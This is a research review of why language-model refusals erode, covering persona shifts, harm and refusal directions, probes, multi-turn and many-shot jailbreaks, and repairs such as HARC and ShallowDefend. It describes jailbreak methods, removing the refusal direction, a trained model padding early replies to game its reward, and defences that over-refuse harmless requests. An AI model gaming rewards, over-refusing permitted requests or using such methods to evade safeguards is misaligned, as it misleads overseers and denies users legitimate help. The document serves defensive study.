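The persona explanation may not apply as well to reasoning models. The three models behind the Assistant Axis either had no training in reasoning or had reasoning switched off, and none was among the most capable of its time. A LessWrong post, *how does reinforcement learning affect models*, argues that heavy reinforcement learning favours whatever earns reward, whether or not any human-like character would do it. As evidence, it cites reasoning that becomes harder for people to read as this training continues. Another post, *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, accepts that personas explain much about current models but points out that drafting several answers and comparing them has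 little to do with character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, but they say it didn't seem to become less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning.

### Whose values are they?

If the persona account is right about some lapses, whether they show unstable values depends on whether the values belong to the assistant persona or to the model that produces it.

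Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences inside Gemma 3 27B. They had the model choose between pairs of tasks, then trained a probe to predict how much it favoured each task. The probe rated harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones when the model spoke as the assistant, but 1.15 points above them when it spoke as an evil character. The model seems to use some of the same machinery to represent the preferences of different characters. The overlap is only partial, since the probe's predictions for the evil character had a correlation of just 0.24 with that character's real choices.

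Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of preferences that stayed the same across all the characters. This is evidence against what Marks and colleagues call the "shoggoth" view, in which an alien agent with its own goals wears the assistant as a mask. It fits better with their "operating system" view, in which the model runs the characters and all the goals belong to them. But if the assistant prefers to avoid harm and the underlying model does not, no underlying preference will restrain another character that takes over.

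Marks and colleagues report one result that complicates this picture. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a task that Claude likes and a harmful one that it dislikes. When the model continued the message, it wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. The base model showed no such preference on average across many versions of the test. So some of the assistant's preferences affect text that the assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Either the model has taken on those preferences itself, or the assistant's character influences everything the model writes.

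Philosophers disagree about what users of a language model are talking to. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that it is something tied to a conversation, not the abstract model. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss Jonathan Birch's opposing view that the characters are projections by the user and have no minds. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the idea that a change of persona is a change of mind, so that a single conversation could contain two minds in succession. One difficulty with this idea is that the second mind would start with access to the first one's memories. The idea also requires personas to have fairly definite boundaries, and *This Is So Claude!* (2026) notes that Beckmann and Butlin regard the evidence for such boundaries as preliminary.

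The model may not have a definite assistant persona to leave. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument by the blogger nostalgebraist that post-training specifies the assistant only loosely, and that the model fills the gaps with patterns from elsewhere. If so, the assistant's values would be unsettled in exactly the situations its training left out.

The persona account therefore doesn't fit neatly under either diagnosis. Like shallow instability, it predicts that a repair that keeps the model in the assistant persona should work against any pressure that acts by changing the persona, and that a reminder that returns the model to that persona should restore refusal. But like deep instability, it also predicts that honesty and other values will change along with refusal, because a new character has its own set of values. *Model vs. User* (2026)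 found that the values models express often shift over a conversation even when nobody has steered the assistant. If the model easily leaves the assistant persona, the system as a whole can be unstable even though the assistant's own values are sound.

The LessWrong post's author gave the commenter a similar reply. The author agreed that personas are closer to being agents than the model is, but said that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe. On this view, optimists about alignment must claim first that it is easy to train a good character, and second that it is easy to make that character dominant, so that it is the one that answers even under realistic pressure. The author takes jailbreaks to be strong evidence against the second claim and weaker evidence against the first. The commenter agreed that the second claim is false.

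I think this reply is right about safety, since the school receives the same forged note whichever character wrote it. A model also hasn't internalised a value if that value disappears when the persona changes. But the distinction matters to anyone trying to fix the problem. Lu and colleagues separate building a good character from keeping the model in it. If the character is already good but the model keeps slipping out of it, teaching the model more ethics would do little to help.

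## Whether the model still recognises the harm while it complies

Returning a model to its assistant persona restores refusal only if the assistant can still tell that the request is harmful. The rival explanations differ on whether a complying model can. If a user has deceived the model, its internal activity should represent the request as harmless. If the model recognises the harm but this no longer leads it to refuse, that activity would still represent the request as harmful. The same would be true if the model were indifferent to harm or playing a character who enjoys it.

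The pupil's chatbot presumably recognised the deception when it refused to forge the note, but it may or may not still have recognised it when it complied a moment later.

### Directions and probes

Each layer of a model produces a vector of thousands of numbers for every token. No single number stands for harm, so researchers look for a pattern by comparing averages. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

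r = average activity on harmful instructions − average activity on harmless instructions

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, and the average was (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference, *r*, is (2, 0), because on average the first number is higher for harmful prompts and the second is the same for both. The dot product of *r* with a new prompt's vector measures how far that vector lies in the harmful direction.

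Arditi and colleagues computed this difference at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the one that best controlled refusal. In 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, erasing that single direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones; for example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

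A probe starts from the same activity but learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number. A simple one computes

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where *h* is the activity, and training adjusts *w* and *b* until the predictions match the labels. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful example gets a higher reading than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

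### Separate signals for harm and refusal

The direction that controls refusal could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two, because the harmful instructions used to find it were also the ones that models refused. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying cases where a model wrongly accepted a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one.

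When the model accepted a harmful instruction, its activity at the instruction's last token clustered with its activity for other harmful instructions. At the last of the marker tokens that follow the instruction, its activity clustered with that for other instructions it accepted. So the activity seems to reflect harm at the end of the instruction and the model's decision a few tokens later.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the harm signal affects models' responses. They gave models harmless instructions, asked whether each instruction could cause harm, and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Without the question, adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions.

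The change to "Certainly" is the more persuasive half of this experiment. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The refusal direction may only make refusal-like words more likely, in which case the model would answer "No" whether or not it had registered harm. Zhao agreed that the direction mostly seems to carry the signal for producing such words, and left open whether models represent the idea of declining at all.

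Even so, the harm signal was hard to remove. Retraining models to accept harmful instructions barely changed it, and some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal without reversing the harm signal. On the model Qwen2, a detector based on the harm signal identified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. The signal did not reveal the harm in the remaining quarter.

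Refusal has since turned out to involve more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding almost any of them made the three models tested refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. The style of refusal depended on the direction, with some producing moral objections and others producing reminders that the model isn't human.

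The different directions thus behave like a single control that makes the model refuse more or less. Joad and colleagues found a shared core of internal features that helps to explain this, though all three of their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Because this control raises refusals of harmless and harmful requests alike, it carries little information about harm, so a weak refusal signal doesn't show that the model has stopped recognising harm.

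### Whether probes detect harm or wording

High accuracy on a familiar dataset is weak evidence of what a probe has learned. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were over 98% accurate on prompts from the datasets used for training. The same probes detected between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two other datasets.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues rewrote harmful prompts to make the subject innocent while keeping the sentence structure. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these correctly and labelled the rest harmful. When the researchers paraphrased the innocent prompts to change their structure, accuracy rose to 83% to 100%. The probes had apparently learned how people phrase harmful requests. A basic classifier that counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original data.

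*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports somewhat better results. Its probes clearly outperformed classifiers given only the words on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. But much of the advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that merely sounded harmful. With the pupil's request, the relevant error is the opposite one, missing a harmful request. A note excusing a boy from gym contains no alarming words, so a probe that depends on them could miss the deception even if the model had recognised it.

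### Conversations in which recognition seems to fade

The best internal evidence for deception comes from *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025). The paper studied Llama-3-8B and a version defended with circuit breakers, which Pressman said were not invincible. Circuit breakers are extra training that pushes a model's internal activity on harmful text far from its original pattern, so that a harmful answer becomes incoherent as the model writes it.

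In the developers' earlier tests of the defence, unfamiliar single-turn attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran 20 automated conversations for each of ten harmful goals, starting with innocent-looking questions and escalating gradually. The conversations succeeded 54.2% of the time against the defended model and 64.2% against the original model.

Repeated attempts might account for much of the gap between 3.8% and 54.2%. Each automated attack allowed up to ten turns and ten retries, and twenty independent tries at 3.8% would succeed at least once 1 − 0.962^20 = 54% of the time. The close match is partly luck, since the opening messages in these conversations don't ask for anything harmful. Still, the gap alone can't show that conversation weakens the defence beyond giving the attacker more tries.

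The internal measurements are more informative. The researchers ran five successful conversations by hand, because the automatic scorer's definition of success didn't always match theirs. They kept the wording of each final harmful reply fixed and varied how many of the preceding turns they gave the model. Probes then labelled every token of the reply as harmful or benign. On single exchanges, the probes were 99.7% accurate for the original model and 99.9% for the defended one.

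The probes tended to label fewer of the reply's tokens harmful when the input included more turns, even though the reply's wording stayed the same. Adding just one earlier turn usually produced the sharpest drop. When the input included the whole conversation, the reply looked more benign than harmful.

Three further tests examined which part of the conversation was responsible:

- Replacing the conversation with a blunt statement of the harmful goal sharply increased the share of tokens labelled harmful.
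- Merging the whole conversation into a single user message changed almost nothing.
- Masking the model's earlier replies, so that they couldn't affect the final one, increased the harmful share in some conversations and barely changed it in others.

Merging the messages so that the model's earlier answers appeared as text from the user barely changed the readings. This weakens the idea that a model gives way because it has already committed itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the attacks work because each message lacks explicitly harmful context, which keeps the model's activity in a benign region and in effect tricks it into complying.

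There were only five conversations, and all used the same style of attack. The probes were also trained only on single exchanges, and the researchers acknowledge that the readings may reflect some other difference between those exchanges and a long conversation. The failures that Wang and colleagues found make this a serious possibility. The conversations also approached the harmful goal indirectly, whereas the pupil said what he wanted in his first message.

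Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran three kinds of automated multi-turn attack on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then computed new harmfulness directions from the final turns of these and harmless conversations. They read each model's activity at the end of the user's message, before the model replied. Harmful conversations became easier to distinguish from harmless ones as they went on, and removing the earlier turns generally made them harder to distinguish.

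They also found that the harmfulness directions were only weakly aligned with a direction separating successful attacks from failed ones. This fits a broken link between recognising harm and refusing, since the model could represent a conversation as increasingly harmful without becoming more likely to refuse. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* similarly reports that the models' activity drifted steadily away from refusal-related patterns over the turns.

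But the separation that Husieva and Alvarez measured could have simpler causes. Later messages in an escalating attack may just be more explicit, as they point out. Their harmless test prompts included a question about why Napoleon invaded Russia, so a direction that tracked sensitive subjects rather than harm would also have scored well. And the study only measured correlations, so it can't show that the harm signal influenced the replies.

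### Recognition that returns during the reply

A model might not recognise the harm in a request until it has begun to answer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for this by measuring both signals before and during the reply. The table shows their results for three kinds of successful jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Kind of jailbreak | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Harm signal during the reply |
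|---|---|---|---|
| Model given a persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Request reworded | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The persona jailbreak is the only one where the model seems to recognise the harm from the start and still comply. The reworded request seems to deceive the model only until the harmful text appears. It also produced a refusal signal without a refusal, which is a reason not to treat that signal as a decision. The pattern was less clear on Qwen-2.5-7B, where both signals stayed moderate to high under persona and reworded prompts alike.

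Chua and colleagues' method makes them more likely to find that the model recognises harm during its reply. They measured the signal at the token where it peaked for each kind of jailbreak. They also computed the harm direction for replies by comparing harmful answers with harmless answers to different requests. A reply that explains how to make a poison would score high on such a direction because of its subject, whether or not the model linked that subject to refusing.

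Their repair gives a better test, because it tries to make use of the signal. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the model's activity and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the same for the refusal direction. On a harmful prompt, the training penalty is

L_harmful = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where *m* is the level that both signals should reach. On a harmless prompt, both should stay at or below zero:

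L_harmless = max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

Suppose *m* is 0.5 and a harmful prompt gives a harm signal of 0.6 but a refusal signal of only 0.1. The harm signal is above *m* and adds no penalty, while the refusal signal falls short by 0.4 and adds a penalty of 0.4. Training can reduce this penalty only by strengthening refusal. Chua and colleagues apply the same rule during the reply, so that harm detected late can still trigger a refusal. They also train the model to write refusals and to keep its answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

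They call this coupling, although the formula adds two separate penalties and doesn't directly make one signal depend on the other. The two directions still became more closely aligned in the layers they trained.

The next table compares the repaired models with the originals and with models that had ordinary refusal training on the same data. Attack success is the average over four jailbreaks, and over-refusal is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that the model declined.

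| | Llama attack success | Llama over-refusal | Qwen attack success | Qwen over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| *HARC* | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

The repair reduced attack success more than fourfold on both models. Ordinary training with the same examples achieved about four fifths of that reduction on Llama and three quarters on Qwen, so coupling doesn't account for all of it. Coupling clearly made refusals more precise. Ordinary training more than doubled over-refusal, while *HARC* cut it by about two thirds. We would expect this if the repaired models were responding more to actual harm than to alarming words.

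The repair's failures also fit this explanation, because strengthening the link to refusal helps little when the model hardly recognises the harm. Against the code disguise, which had suppressed both signals before the reply, attack success fell only from 35% to 29% on Llama and from 42% to 34% on Qwen. Against the other three attacks, it fell to between 1% and 14%. On the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, however, the code disguise's success fell from 69% to 24%, so the repair can help against that attack too.

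Chua and colleagues say their method has no recognition of harm to use when a model is deceived about both the request and its own answer. Someone with access to the weights could also undo the repair with about 160 harmful examples. None of the four jailbreaks escalated gradually over a conversation, so the results don't show whether coupling would prevent refusals from eroding.

### Recognition deep into a harmful answer

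In their Any-Depth Alignment experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that much of a model's tendency to refuse comes from the marker tokens before its reply. They also tracked how well the model recognised harm as a harmful answer grew longer. They interrupted answers at different depths, reinserted the marker tokens and read the model's internal activity there. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart with depth, and probes reached over 99.5% accuracy. At the last token of the answer itself, however, they became harder to tell apart with depth.

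Some of the growing clarity was inevitable, because several hundred tokens of a harmful answer give any reader or classifier better evidence of harm than a disguised request does. The models' behaviour is harder to dismiss. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment without a probe, in which they inserted the markers and let the model continue. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer that someone else had written, Gemma-2-9B normally refused to continue at most 1.3% of the time. With the markers, it refused 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the set of requests. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens, but over 95% of the time after 500 tokens with the markers.

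This is some of the best evidence for a broken link between recognising harm and refusing. Inserting the markers, a few tokens with no moral content, made the models refuse again even though the harmful text was unchanged. Training may simply have tied refusals to these markers, but the models still had to distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. With the markers inserted, Gemma almost never refused to continue ordinary answers about mathematics or general knowledge.

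The same markers come before every reply in a conversation, yet the models that Salmani and Lewis tested still became less safe. One difference is that the experiment put the markers straight after the harmful text, so the model had nothing else to respond to. In a conversation, a user's message comes in between, giving the model a new request to answer that may look harmless.

### Why the readings disagree

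These studies measured different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Situation | Where they read the activity | What the probe or direction learned from | Harm signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Gradual escalation | Tokens of the final reply | Single exchanges | Fades with more turns in view |
| Husieva and Alvarez | Three kinds of multi-turn attack | End of the user's message | Multi-turn conversations | Clearer in later turns |
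| Chua and colleagues | Jailbreak prompts | End of the prompt, then the reply | Single exchanges | Depends on the jailbreak, then returns |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harmful answer already begun | Markers inserted into the answer | Harmful and harmless conversations | Clearer deeper into the answer |

Token position explains part of the disagreement. Activity at the end of a user's message reflects what the user has asked for, while activity in the middle of a reply also helps select the next word. The harm could therefore be easy to detect at one position and hard to detect at the other, as Zhang and colleagues found within a single answer.

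How the probes were trained probably explains more. A probe trained on single exchanges measures whether a reply resembles harmful single exchanges, while a direction computed from conversations measures whether harmful conversations differ consistently from harmless ones. Activity in a harmful conversation can move out of the region that the older probe labels harmful and still be easy for a new probe to distinguish from activity in harmless conversations. If that is what happens, the findings of Bullwinkel et al. and of Husieva and Alvarez could both be right.

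Much published safety training also uses single exchanges, so a model's refusals may depend on the same patterns as the older probe. Information about harm would then survive in a long conversation, but in a form that doesn't trigger refusal. A single-turn probe would make this look like deception, although the two would only be disconnected. This is speculative. Researchers could test it by strengthening the multi-turn harm signal inside a model and seeing whether refusal returns, but Husieva and Alvarez leave this for future work.

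Recognition of the harm seems most likely to fade when a user disguises the goal or splits it into innocent-looking pieces. The pupil made a plain request, was refused and kept asking, which none of the four studies examined. His request stayed visible throughout, and the chatbot had already explained what was wrong with it. Deception is therefore a less likely explanation for what happened, and the chatbot probably still recognised the problem when it complied, though nobody has measured this directly.

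In settings simpler than repeated pressure, models do sometimes recognise harm and comply anyway. *SafeDepth* (2026) trained a probe on a model's sixteenth layer that separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. By the twentieth layer, 62 of 200 harmful prompts had a reading on the harmful side but still got a harmful answer. The study also found that a single intervention in the computation of later layers could reverse the outcome, even when the signal of harm in earlier layers was strong.

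### Recognising harm and caring about it

A readable signal shows that the model has information about harm, but not that it has any tendency to avoid harm, since even models without safety training contain the signal. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes trained on base models worked about as well on the chat and reasoning models derived from them, although the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees.

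Tracking harm helps a base model predict text, because a passage about poisoning someone's tea continues differently from one about brewing it. The pupil also recognises that the note would deceive his school, and he wants it for that reason.

We learn more from interventions than from probes. When Zhao and colleagues strengthened the harm signal, models refused harmless requests, so the signal can cause refusal in those models. This is evidence against the view that they are completely indifferent to harm. But their tendency to act on the signal could still be so weak that almost any competing pressure overrides it. On Millière's account, for example, a model may recognise the harm and still follow whichever norm the conversation makes most prominent.

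The success of *HARC* doesn't decide between these possibilities either. Training that attaches refusal to an existing harm signal could restore a broken link in a model that already tended to avoid harm, or create a new link in a model that had no such tendency. After training, both models would refuse the same requests, and a probe would find the same two signals active in each.

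## Whether repairs carry over to pressure they were not trained on

Shallow and deep instability should produce different results when a repaired model meets a kind of pressure its training didn't cover. Suppose a developer trains the pupil's chatbot on hundreds of conversations in which users complain about slow service, until complaints stop working. The pupil then tries flattery, or says that his friend's chatbot wrote a note straight away. He should mostly fail if the fault was shallow, but succeed about as often as he did before the training if it was deep.

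Real repairs usually fall somewhere in between, which a simple ratio can express:

carry-over = share of failures removed under new pressure / share of failures removed under trained pressure

A repair that ends 90% of failures under the trained pressure and 45% under a new one has a carry-over of 0.5, the ratio of the second figure to the first. A high ratio can mislead, because a model that refuses more of everything will also refuse more under new pressure without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. We therefore also need to measure how often it refuses harmless requests. A low ratio may only mean that the repair missed the underlying fault, so a high ratio is more informative than a low one.

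Staged training worked on subjects that its data barely covered, but *HARC* did little for the smaller models when harmful requests were disguised. Neither was tested against a person who could change tactics.

### Human testers against the defences of 2024

Until 2024, researchers mostly tested defences with automated, single-turn attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) instead commissioned experienced human testers, who could hold whole conversations. They tested four defences, all on versions of Llama-3-8B, a model long since superseded. A tester had up to 30 minutes for each of 240 harmful requests. If the first tester got only part of an answer, a second started afresh. Human reviewers and a language model then checked the successes.

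The testers succeeded on 70.4% of the requests against a defence called Cygnet, whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for the automated attacks in their own paper. Against the other three defences, the testers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than the combined rate of six automated attacks.

Resistance to automated attacks didn't predict which defence would do better against people. Cygnet had outperformed circuit breakers in automated tests, yet the human testers broke Cygnet more often. (Bullwinkel and colleagues later found that attacks on circuit breakers succeeded 54.2% of the time in conversations, against 3.8% for single-turn attacks.) The testers also broke a third defence, which had trained the model to refuse partway through a harmful answer, much as Qi and colleagues' recovery examples do.

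The defences clearly failed to carry over, but several things changed at once. The testers were people, who could use many turns, adapt to each reply and send as many messages as half an hour allowed. About 92% of their successes took more than one turn, but nobody asked them to try with only one. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the results one-to-one with those of the automated attacks. The study therefore shows that the defences didn't stop a determined person, but not how much the extra turns contributed.

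### How harmful examples wear down resistance

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) put a long series of invented exchanges in models' context, in which an assistant granted harmful requests it should have refused. Claude 2.0 still refused after five such exchanges but consistently complied after 256.

The researchers tracked the probability that a model gave to a particular harmful answer after *n* examples, and found that on average

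−ln P(harmful answer) = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side works as a measure of resistance, since it is large when the harmful answer is unlikely. C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly examples wear the resistance down, and K is a floor. If K is zero, taking logarithms gives a straight line:

ln(resistance) = ln C − α × ln n

Training can raise this line by increasing C or flatten it by reducing α, and the difference between the two is large. Suppose α is 0.5 and the model counts as broken when resistance falls to 1, where the harmful answer has a 37% chance.

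| | Chance of the harmful answer after one example | Examples needed to break the model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (C = 8, α = 0.5) | 0.03% | 64 |
| Starting level doubled (C = 16, α = 0.5) | 0.00001% | 256 |
| Slope halved (C = 8, α = 0.25) | 0.03% | 4,096 |

Doubling C makes the model look about 3,000 times safer in a test with one example, but an attacker needs only four times as many examples to break it. Halving the slope doesn't change the result of the one-example test, but the attacker then needs 64 times as many examples. A developer who relied on short tests would therefore choose to double C, which protects the model less against long attacks.

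Anil and colleagues found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mainly raised the starting level and did not reduce the slope. They then trained models on the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten harmful examples followed by a proper reply, and tested the supervised version on prompts with up to 30. This training changed only the starting level, and according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), it "merely delayed the jailbreak". Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have steeper slopes because they learned faster from examples.

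Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation for the fixed slope. They treat the model as if it were weighing up which kind of text it is continuing. In a simplified form of their law, each harmful example multiplies the odds of harmful behaviour by the same factor *r*:

odds after n examples = starting odds × r^n

If *r* is 10, a model with starting odds of one in a thousand reaches even odds after three examples. If training cuts the starting odds to one in a million, it takes six. (The power law would also predict a finite delay, but a longer one.) The researchers fitted their law to the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that safety training had made harmful behaviour less likely initially but no harder to bring back with examples. Light fine-tuning had much the same effect on small models that the researchers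 trained from scratch.

This looks like deep instability, because the training changed where the model started but left it just as easy to move. But Anil and colleagues found similar power laws for harmless tasks such as answering trivia questions, so the slope may reflect a general ability to learn from examples, which developers want to keep. The attack is also related to erosion but not the same. It fills the context with concessions the model never made, whereas the pupil's chatbot had itself refused twice before it wrote the note.

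### Training that did flatten the slope

The slope was easier to change than the 2024 results suggested. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, retrained the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 prompts. Some contained many harmful or insulting examples and ended with a proper reply, and others were ordinary conversations. The training flattened the slope on all four test sets and often removed it. With 48 harmful examples in the prompt, the original model was highly vulnerable, while the retrained one almost never gave an inappropriate answer. The retrained model also refused fewer harmless requests, so it hadn't simply become stricter.

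Two of the test sets came from sources that the training hadn't used, so the repair carried over to new requests. It is less clear whether it carried over to longer prompts. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested beyond that range, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on 8 to 49 harmful examples and tested on up to 48. They projected that failures on one test set would begin at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That was four times the context they used, but some models could already take a million tokens in 2024, according to Anthropic's summary.

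Changing the prompt can work where retraining fails. Anil and colleagues tested two prompt changes against an attack that used 205 harmful examples and succeeded 61% of the time. Putting examples of refusals before the attack lowered its success rate only to 54%, but putting written warnings before and after it lowered the rate to 2%. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) presents a related defence that adds one fixed safety example and needs no retraining.

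The warnings in effect test whether a reminder restores refusal. All 205 harmful examples were still in the model's context, so it must still have been able to refuse, as shallow instability predicts. But the attack ended there, so we don't know whether the refusals would have held if the user had pressed again.

### What the theorem of Wolf and colleagues proves

The theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) requires more than its abstract suggests. The abstract describes it as covering any behaviour that a model has some chance of showing. The theorem is usually cited to support the conclusion that no repair can ever work, on the grounds that examples can always overcome a low starting probability.

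It treats the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = α × P_bad + (1 − α) × P_good

(This α is a weight and has nothing to do with the slope above.) A scoring function rates every sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. The theorem then makes three assumptions:

1. The bad part has some weight, however small, so α is greater than zero.
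2. After any prompt whatsoever, the bad part's next sentence has an average score of γ or lower, where γ is negative.
3. On text written by the bad part, the two parts' predictions for the next sentence keep differing by more than some fixed amount β on average, however long the text gets. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Given these, for any small margin ε there is a prompt of

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

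sentences after which the whole model's next sentence has an average score below γ + ε. The proof works much like Arora and colleagues' formula. Each sentence that is typical of the bad part multiplies that part's relative weight by roughly e^β, until it dominates.

Wolf and colleagues estimated that ln(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 for the Llama models they studied, and β between 5 and 20. If ln(1/α) is 18, the bad part has a weight of about one in 66 million. With β at 5 and a margin of 0.1, the formula then gives a prompt of only 4.3 sentences. Making the bad part another million times rarer would add fewer than three sentences.

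The second assumption is the demanding one, because it requires the bad part to keep behaving badly after every prompt, even one made up entirely of kindness and good advice. The theorem doesn't cover a model that sometimes slips but has no such part. So Wolf and colleagues claim more than they proved when they write that an adversarial prompt can reverse "any realistic alignment process on frozen LLMs".

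The theorem also guarantees that a prompt exists but doesn't give users a way to find it. The proof takes the prompt from the bad part, which nobody can extract from a real model. Wolf and colleagues instead used text from a copy of the model fine-tuned to behave badly, and it made Llama-2-13B-Chat disagreeable within a few sentences. But being disagreeable is very different from giving instructions for a weapon. The guarantee also covers only the model's next sentence, and harmful help usually takes many.

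A second theorem, about conversations, fits erosion rather badly. The model's good replies enter the context and strengthen its well-behaved part, so the user has to write more. Wolf and colleagues estimate that each sentence of the model's replies requires at least two or three extra sentences from the user. If the pupil's chatbot wrote two refusals of three sentences each, he would need at least 12 to 18 more sentences before the guarantee applied, but he succeeded with one complaint. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its lengths are upper bounds and a shorter prompt may work, but the theorem can't explain why so little pressure was enough.

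It also doesn't show whether a fault is shallow or deep. A model could contain a bad part with a small weight whether it has a faulty link to refusal, has no settled values, or nearly always acts on good values. In practice, these models differ in how much work it takes to find a prompt that brings the bad part out.

### Deciding before replying

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) comes closest to directly testing whether repairs carry over in multi-turn conversations. It has the model write a short assessment of what the user really wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, then its reply.

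The researchers trained this habit by reinforcement learning on whole conversations, half of them harmless and half taken from five kinds of multi-turn attack. Because they knew in advance which conversations were harmful, they could grade the last turn by a simple rule:

reward = 1 if the decision is correct and a reply follows it, otherwise 0

Requiring a reply prevents the model from earning the reward by writing "refuse" and stopping. When the length limit applied to the whole conversation, the model learned to pad its early, easy replies until it had no room left to answer the difficult last message, so the researchers limited each reply separately. They also trained a second version, in which a classifier graded the reply and the model could choose to redirect the user to something safe.

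The tests of the method used two models and fourteen benchmarks, of which five measured safety, six general ability and three helpfulness. The table gives the share of unsafe outcomes for the version trained on its decisions.

| Safety test | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Qwen3-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (same source of requests as training) | 45.5% | 1.2% | 50.8% | 2.9% |
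| HarmBench (new source of requests) | 37.5% | 0.5% | 47.5% | 2.4% |
| MultiBreak (new attacks) | 40.2% | 3.4% | 76.2% | 2.4% |
| CoSafe (new attacks) | 15.1% | 1.6% | 17.4% | 0.7% |
| Li and colleagues' human conversations | 62.0% | 41.5% | 77.7% | 24.8% |

If we take AdvBench as the trained pressure, carry-over to MultiBreak and CoSafe is above 0.9 for both models, which would be hard to explain if they had only memorised the five kinds of attack. Carry-over to the human conversations is 0.72 for Qwen and only 0.34 for Llama.

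Even these lower figures may overstate how well the repair carries over. Two of the five kinds of attack in training came from Li and colleagues' list of tactics, so the human conversations weren't entirely new to the model. The test also replayed user messages from recorded conversations that had succeeded against other models. A live tester would try something else after a refusal, but these messages were fixed, and the paper acknowledges that it didn't test attackers who adapt.

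The gap between automated and human pressure also appears with other methods. The researchers trained six other defences on the same data. On Llama, the best of these, X-Boundary, cut unsafe outcomes from 45.5% to 2.1% on AdvBench but only from 62% to 48% on the human conversations, a carry-over of 0.24.

Some of the improvement came from refusing more in general. On two sets of harmless requests that sound alarming, retraining raised Llama's refusal rate from 10% to 20% on the first set and from 30% to 54% on the second. Qwen's rose from 7% to 26% and from 16% to 57%. A model that turns away more than half of such requests would annoy many people with legitimate questions, though the paper's abstract describes the loss of helpfulness as modest. Scores for general ability hardly changed. Conversation ratings fell slightly for Llama and rose for Qwen.

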